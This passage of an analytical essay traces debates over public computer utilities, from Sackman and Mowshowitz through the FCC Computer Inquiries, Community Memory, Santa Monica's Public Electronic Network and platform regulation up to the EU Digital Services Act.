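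Sackman's view that society, not the marketplace, should shape the new individualism is only partly convincing. The case against the market is fairly strong, because companies design services for people who can pay, so a poor family's needs would count for less. But society would have to act through a council or agency, and the idea of officials shaping other people's individuality is uncomfortable. Sackman's view is more attractive if the public sets only the terms of access and privacy and lets people decide how to use the service.

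Sackman doubted that computer professionals, whom he described as technologically oriented and disinclined to take on humanistic problems, would pursue measures such as certification, user safeguards and price regulation unprompted. Certification might have appealed to them, since professions often welcome rules that keep competitors out. It would have been harder to win their support for user safeguards and price regulation.

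### Mowshowitz's objection

Abbe Mowshowitz, then a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, thought the problem went deeper than neglect by the profession. His lecture *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (1977) concerned computers in large organizations, not Sackman's plan, but it challenges a central hope behind that plan. He argued that computers are instruments but not neutral ones, and called it "purely wishful thinking" to suppose that people could use them to share power as easily as managers were using them to consolidate it.

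Mowshowitz based this on how organizations had used machinery before. Factory owners divided a craftsman's work into simple steps, gave the steps to machines and kept control for themselves. Computers let senior managers do the same with decisions. Middle managers lost some of their independence as their work became more routine, while reports flowed up the hierarchy and commands flowed down. Mowshowitz accepted that the technology could, in principle, support a very different kind of organization, but he did not expect the people who bought it to want one.

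In Mowshowitz's main example, officials trying to reform welfare use computers to handle the paperwork. Computers are good at tracking transactions, so the project shifts to catching fraud and standardizing reports. Caseworkers spend more of their time gathering data, and nobody carries out the original reform. Mowshowitz cited Ida Hoos's assessment of a failed attempt to apply systems analysis to welfare in California in the 1960s, in which the analysts had based the administration's information needs on what computers could do. He granted that a well-designed system might cut paperwork and help eligible people get their benefits. But he thought that once an agency had paid for the equipment, it would resist giving it up.

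The argument is strongest as an account of incentives, since an agency that buys a computer to control its costs will probably use it for that. Mowshowitz conceded that the effects on social workers "can only be surmised," and some of his other evidence is poor. To show that larger factories had brought little benefit, he claimed that the cars of the 1970s were not appreciably different in function, durability or reliability from those of fifty years earlier. Cars had improved noticeably since the Model T, but his point about welfare does not depend on this comparison.

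Mowshowitz also attacked the comparison of management to science, in which a manager identifies a problem, tests possible solutions and chooses the best, much as a scientist tests hypotheses. But a manager is trying to advance the organization's goals, and the comparison makes it easy to treat those goals as everybody's. Sackman's own method is uncomfortably close to this model, though the criticism applies less to him than to most managers because he wanted the public to debate the goals and authorize the experiments. Mowshowitz believed that nothing could replace universal participation in public affairs, but he thought talk of it was empty while computers were widening the gap between managers and everyone else.

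Sackman's public trials would address part of this. A town testing a computerized welfare service could decide beforehand to measure how many eligible people received benefits, how long caseworkers spent with them, and how much fraud the system caught. If fewer eligible people received benefits and caseworkers spent less time with them, residents would find out while the system was still a prototype, which is cheaper to abandon than a national system.

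But some harms would not appear in the measurements. Mowshowitz described the sociologist Edward Peeples, who had gathered anecdotal evidence that thousands of poor Americans relied on pet food for a significant part of their diet. Peeples rejected calls for a national survey because people were unlikely to volunteer something so humiliating. They would hardly be more willing to enter it into a terminal run by the welfare office. Officials can also distort figures. Mowshowitz recalled Pentagon reports from Vietnam that listed more bridges destroyed by air strikes than could have existed in the region.

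The trials also do not by themselves change who is in charge. If the welfare office owns the system and manages the files, it can choose what residents see and continue after a bad result. Regulation could limit that power if the regulator could get the records without asking the welfare office. An independent file manager like the one Clarke proposed would help, as would a rule ending the trial unless residents vote to continue it. Both would have to be in place before the first terminal was connected, but the planners had not yet agreed on who would own the system or manage its files.

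## Public networks and platform regulation after 1971

In March 1971, the year of Sackman's book, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, decided not to regulate computer services the way it regulated the telephone. This settled a question related to ownership, which the planners of the CIU were still arguing about in 1972. Over the next two decades, the people who built public networks had to work out ownership, funding and rules for themselves.

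### The Computer Inquiries

The decision ended the first of three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries. This first inquiry began with Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's bureau for common carriers (businesses such as telephone companies that must carry everyone's traffic without unfair discrimination). According to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and Computer Inquiry I 1966-1967*, Strassburg had thought of the FCC and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, as partners, but by late 1966 he realized that people would want to connect computers to telephone lines in ways AT&T would resist. He arranged lectures on computing for the commissioners, and one of the lecturers was Paul Baran, who later wrote the CIU chapter on communications. At least one of the CIU's planners had therefore spoken directly to the regulators, but this does not show that Sackman's own ideas reached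 them.

*The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) explains why the FCC did not treat data processing companies as common carriers but set special rules for telephone companies that entered the business. Many firms already sold data processing, and the FCC found "no natural or economic barriers to free entry." Without special rules, however, a telephone company could charge a rival computer service $16 a month for a line and its own service $8, and win customers without offering anything better. It could also use telephone revenue to cover its losses on computing. The FCC therefore required telephone companies to sell data processing through separate affiliates and to treat competitors' services as well as their own.

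Communication and data processing were hard to tell apart. According to Cannon's *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (2003), the FCC first tried to separate computers that ran the network from computers that people reached over a telephone line. Many services combined communication with data processing, and the FCC had to judge these hybrids case by case. In the second inquiry, decided in 1980, it classified services instead of machines. A "basic" service only moves information, while an "enhanced" service does more, such as restructuring the information or letting a customer interact with stored data. For example, the telephone line to a library is a basic service, but searching the library's catalog over that line is an enhanced one.

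Nearly everything the CIU's planners wanted to offer would have counted as enhanced services, so the public utility regulation that Sackman called for in 1972 would have covered the telephone lines but not those services. Oxman, who worked for the FCC, gives this policy much of the credit for the growth of the Internet, while Cannon concludes only that it contributed. But the unregulated services depended on the regulated lines. Telephone companies had to sell those lines to competitors at published rates, and a 1968 ruling let customers attach their own equipment, which later included modems. The history supports both Fano's belief that computer services could compete and the case for strict rules for the owners of the lines.

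Congress wrote the distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which calls the two categories "telecommunications service" and "information service" and imposes common-carrier duties only on the former. Broadband was hard to classify. In 1998 the FCC treated a high-speed line to the home as telecommunications because a different company usually provided the Internet access. In 2002 it decided that a cable company selling both together offered a single information service. It reclassified broadband generally as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2018, and reversed itself again in 2024 because it wanted to stop providers from blocking or slowing websites.

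On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 2024 order in *In re MCP No. 185*. The statute defines an information service as the "offering of a capability" for retrieving information, among other things. The judges reasoned that a broadband company offers that capability when it lets a customer fetch a film from Netflix, even though Netflix stores the film. The FCC objected that telephone service would then qualify too, since callers retrieve information from their friends. The judges replied that the statute refers to data stored on a computer, which excludes a person's thoughts.

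Nobody in the case disputed that sites such as Facebook and Google offer information services. The FCC had not proposed full utility regulation for broadband, since its order left out price controls. The court later refused to rehear the case, and Broadband Breakfast reported that the deadline for seeking Supreme Court review passed on August 8, 2025. Some states still have their own rules, and Congress could change the law, but under the court's reading of the federal statute, neither broadband companies nor platforms are common carriers.

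### Community Memory

While the FCC was classifying services, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area built something close to a small public utility, called Community Memory. According to an essay in the magazine Logic, ONE, an experimental community of artists and technical workers, obtained a surplus time-sharing mainframe from an insurance company. In August 1973, its members connected the mainframe by telephone to a teletype in Leopold's Records, a shop in Berkeley, where anyone could type ADD to post a message or FIND to search for one.

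The first version had three terminals and served at most 150 people a day. *Open Collective Memory Systems*, an enthusiastic essay about the project, calls it possibly the first working prototype of a free-standing "public information utility." Users made up their own categories, and no central authority edited or certified what they wrote. The name and the ambition resemble Sackman's, but Williamson (2010), in *Ambivalent Memories of Virtual Community*, traces the project to volunteer telephone switchboards whose changing staff had to keep collecting the same information.

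People used each terminal differently. Musicians looked for bands at the record shop, and customers at a hardware store arranged barter. The terminal at a public library in the Mission District, a poor part of San Francisco, became little more than a graffiti board. Free access alone gave people there little reason to use it for anything else.

The supporters estimated in their essay that a full public system would cost about $100 per citizen to set up and $30 per citizen a year to run. A city of 100,000 would have needed $10 million to start and $3 million a year after that. Community Memory could not raise the money even for a much smaller system. Its first trial ended after about 14 months. The organizers started a software company to pay for a better version, then quarreled over whether to sell a product to a US Navy weapons laboratory.

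Community Memory opened a second system in Berkeley in 1984, with terminals at four locations, including member-owned grocery stores. The system closed in 1988 after the grocery stores failed and a department store took offense at a message. Community Memory had avoided city ownership and outside investors, but it depended on others to lend it floor space.

The third version, from 1989, had ten terminals in places such as libraries and laundromats. Reading was free and posting cost a quarter, mainly to discourage abuse and random typing. The supporters had foreseen such abuse in their essay, which gave the example of a jealous competitor filling a yoga teacher's public file with lies. They had suggested that new customs and perhaps sanctions would develop. The fee was a sanction of sorts, but it also discouraged some people who had something useful to say.

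Williamson, a programmer on the system, became disillusioned with it. The staff loaded the agendas of city council meetings, and perhaps one person a month read any of them. Williamson concluded that the technology encouraged passivity because "very few people think of themselves as sources of information." This is an unhappy employee's judgment, and the earlier barter and music listings count against it. The council agendas better support Churchman's doubt that easier access would create much demand for public information.

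### Santa Monica's Public Electronic Network

Santa Monica, a seaside city of about 87,000 people next to Los Angeles, opened its Public Electronic Network (PEN) on February 21, 1989. Residents could use it for free, from a home computer or a public terminal, to read city documents, search the library catalog, send e-mail to city departments and join public discussions called conferences. The city ran PEN on a separate computer so that users could not reach police or personnel files.

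*Citizens Find it Easier to Communicate with Cities and Counties* (MacDonald, 1990), published in a Hewlett-Packard newsletter, gives figures for roughly the first ten months. More than 1,700 residents registered. City Hall answered 2,407 e-mails, normally within a day, while residents and officials posted over 50,000 responses in the conferences, about 20 for every e-mail. Hewlett-Packard had supplied the computer and had every reason to praise the system, but the proportions show that residents mostly used it to talk to one another, although the city had built it as a way to reach City Hall.

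Kevin McKeown, who chaired the PEN users' group and later became mayor, recalls in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Public Electronic Network* that public terminals accounted for 20 to 25 percent of use. Some of the people using them were homeless, and they explained in PEN's conferences that they could not look for work without showers, clean clothes and somewhere to leave their belongings. Housed and homeless users formed a group, took a proposal to the city council in May 1990 and won a center with showers, washing machines and lockers. Rogers, Collins-Jarvis and Schmitz (1994), in *The PEN project in Santa Monica*, also found that public terminals could help disadvantaged groups exchange information and take political action.

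This is probably the best evidence from either system for Sackman's hopes. People with very little power used a public terminal to tell their neighbors about a problem, and the city acted. They also needed a council willing to listen and had to meet and organize offline.

The Los Angeles Times article *Traffic Cops on the Information Superhighway* (1994) reports that a few users then monopolized the conferences with personal attacks and drove away many moderates. Use fell from a peak of about 7,000 log-ons a month to 5,000 by 1994. Those 5,000 came from about 500 people, roughly 0.6 percent of the population. McKeown recalls that some men posted sexual fantasies about women on PEN, and that women formed a group to ignore the attackers and start their own discussions.

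In February 1993 the city threatened to close some conferences, but it compromised after an outcry. Moderators took over the most heated subjects, such as rent control and homelessness, and limited users to about 400 words a message and two messages a day on each item. They did not judge content, because the First Amendment restricts how a government may regulate speech in a forum it runs. Some of the worst offenders moved to unmoderated conferences on subjects such as recipes and space. Sackman had worried about a tyranny of the majority, but the immediate trouble on PEN came from a small minority of users with plenty of time.

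*The Politics of Citizen Access Technology*, a 1992 study by Kendall Guthrie and William Dutton, compared "public information utilities" in four cities. The contrast between Santa Monica and nearby Pasadena shows how politics influenced the design of these systems. Pasadena's library system, as MacDonald describes it, offered lists of officials, events, organizations and schools. People could read them only at library terminals during opening hours, and could not reply. In Santa Monica, a tenants' coalition had won a rent-control vote in 1979 and control of City Hall in 1981, and its activists wanted participatory democracy. A city with that history was more likely to build a system that let residents reply.

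Tulare County, in central California, took a third approach to citizen access. Its touch-screen system let welfare applicants enter their own information while software worked out whether they were eligible. This arrangement was close to what Mowshowitz had warned about in welfare offices.

Agre (2002) argues in *Real-Time Politics* that people in an institution take up a technology to pursue goals they already have, so computer networks amplify existing politics more than they replace it. This explanation fits the California cases fairly well, but money mattered too. Berkeley was hardly less political than Santa Monica, and in March 1988 a member of Community Memory wrote to Santa Monica's computer director that he wished Berkeley would sponsor such a system. Santa Monica, however, had $350,000 worth of donated equipment and a staff already used to e-mail.

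Participation was also unequal on a national system. In *Virtual Democracy at the Clinton White House*, Hacker and Todino report from a 1994 survey that only 20 percent of users of the White House's e-mail service were women, 75 percent had a college education, and a third worked for political causes or candidates. Participation in PEN may have been more equal, since a university study that McKeown quotes found that age, income and education were unrelated to how often people used it. But that finding does not show that registered users resembled the city as a whole.

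### Platforms as utilities

Today's platforms reach far more people than any community network did, which has revived the utility argument. The essay in Logic proposes treating platforms and Internet providers as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity, and organizing them outside the market under democratic control. It cites Martin Greenberger of MIT, who argued in 1964 that only regulation could guarantee that a national computer utility would be accessible to everyone, fairly priced and maintained. The essay also objects to platforms making money by collecting personal data in exchange for free services. Its argument resembles Sackman's attack on the market, but it draws on Greenberger and Community Memory rather than on Sackman.

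The market has come closer to what the planners agreed in 1972 on access than on anything else. The Sixth Circuit notes that more than 90 percent of American households subscribe to broadband, and most large platforms are free to use. But few people have a right to these services. A platform can close an account, much as the department store could remove Community Memory's terminal, and a household that cannot pay for a connection generally goes without. A utility's duty to serve would help people in both situations.

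The planners never agreed on who should own the information utilities, and investors came to own most of the large platforms. Utility regulation could leave that ownership in place. Control of information has changed more than ownership. In 1972 the dispute was about who would manage files of public records. A platform also holds what its users write and a record of what they do, and it decides which posts other people see first. Requiring it to carry every lawful post would do little to limit its control over that order.

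Such a rule would also face the speech objection. PEN had to tolerate nearly all lawful speech because a government owned it, and its most constructive users left. A private platform with a common carrier's duty to accept everyone might end up in the same position. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws restricting how platforms moderate posts, the US Supreme Court also indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to include in a feed. This constitutional objection is strong against rules about which posts to display but weaker against a duty to explain why an account was closed.

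Natural monopoly, which Fano saw in power companies, also describes platforms poorly, because starting a second social network doesn't require digging up streets. But Agre points out that information businesses have large economies of scale and that established companies can be nearly impossible to dislodge. Users also want to be where other users are. If one network has nine million members and another has one million, a newcomer can reach nine times as many people on the first, even if the second is better designed. The interconnection Fano had suggested for computer utilities would directly reduce the larger network's advantage, whereas regulating prices would achieve little when the service is already free.

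The innovation objection rests mostly on the history of the Internet. The Free State Foundation (2025), which favors light regulation, welcomed the Sixth Circuit's ruling because it would keep "innovative broadband networks" free of utility rules. Platforms could make the same argument, and it has some force, because officials who had to approve each new feature would delay good ones along with bad ones. But the Computer Inquiries suggest that regulation can also help innovation. New services flourished partly because regulators stopped telephone companies from favoring their own services, and a similar rule might help small companies that now depend on a large platform to reach customers.

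State control is the most serious objection to public ownership. A government that ran a national platform would hold its users' private messages and could be tempted to make its critics harder to find. Constitutional limits kept Santa Monica's moderators from controlling content, but a government with weaker courts would face fewer restraints. Regulating private owners carries less of this risk, especially if the rules cover equal treatment and disclosure and give officials no say over individual posts.

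### The European test

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, takes roughly this approach. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It concentrates on the effects of the service and does not regulate ownership or prices, so it is a good test of how close current law comes to Sackman's public experiments.

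Each of these companies must assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children, at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must then take reasonable measures to reduce them. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year, and the company publishes the reports, though it may remove confidential material. Regulators can require the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them.

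These duties were in operation by 2026. In late 2024, companies published their first assessments, made in 2023, along with the first audits. The newest part, detailed rules letting approved researchers request internal data, took effect on October 29, 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public.

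Sackman would have recognized the continual testing and the published results. He would probably have objected that the company does most of the work itself, since it writes the assessment, chooses and pays the auditor, and decides how to measure harm. Researchers can challenge its conclusions, but usually only after millions of people have used the feature for months.

Suppose a video platform wants to change its feed to keep people watching longer. Under the Act, it might have to assess the risk to children's sleep before the launch and take steps to reduce it. In an experiment like Sackman's, a public body would help choose beforehand what to measure, such as hours of sleep as well as hours of viewing. Some users would get the new feed and others would keep the old one, everyone could see the results, and the change would need public approval to continue. Large platforms already run the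 technical part of this experiment all the time, by showing different versions of a feature to different users and comparing what they do. But the company chooses the question, and users seldom know they are in an experiment.
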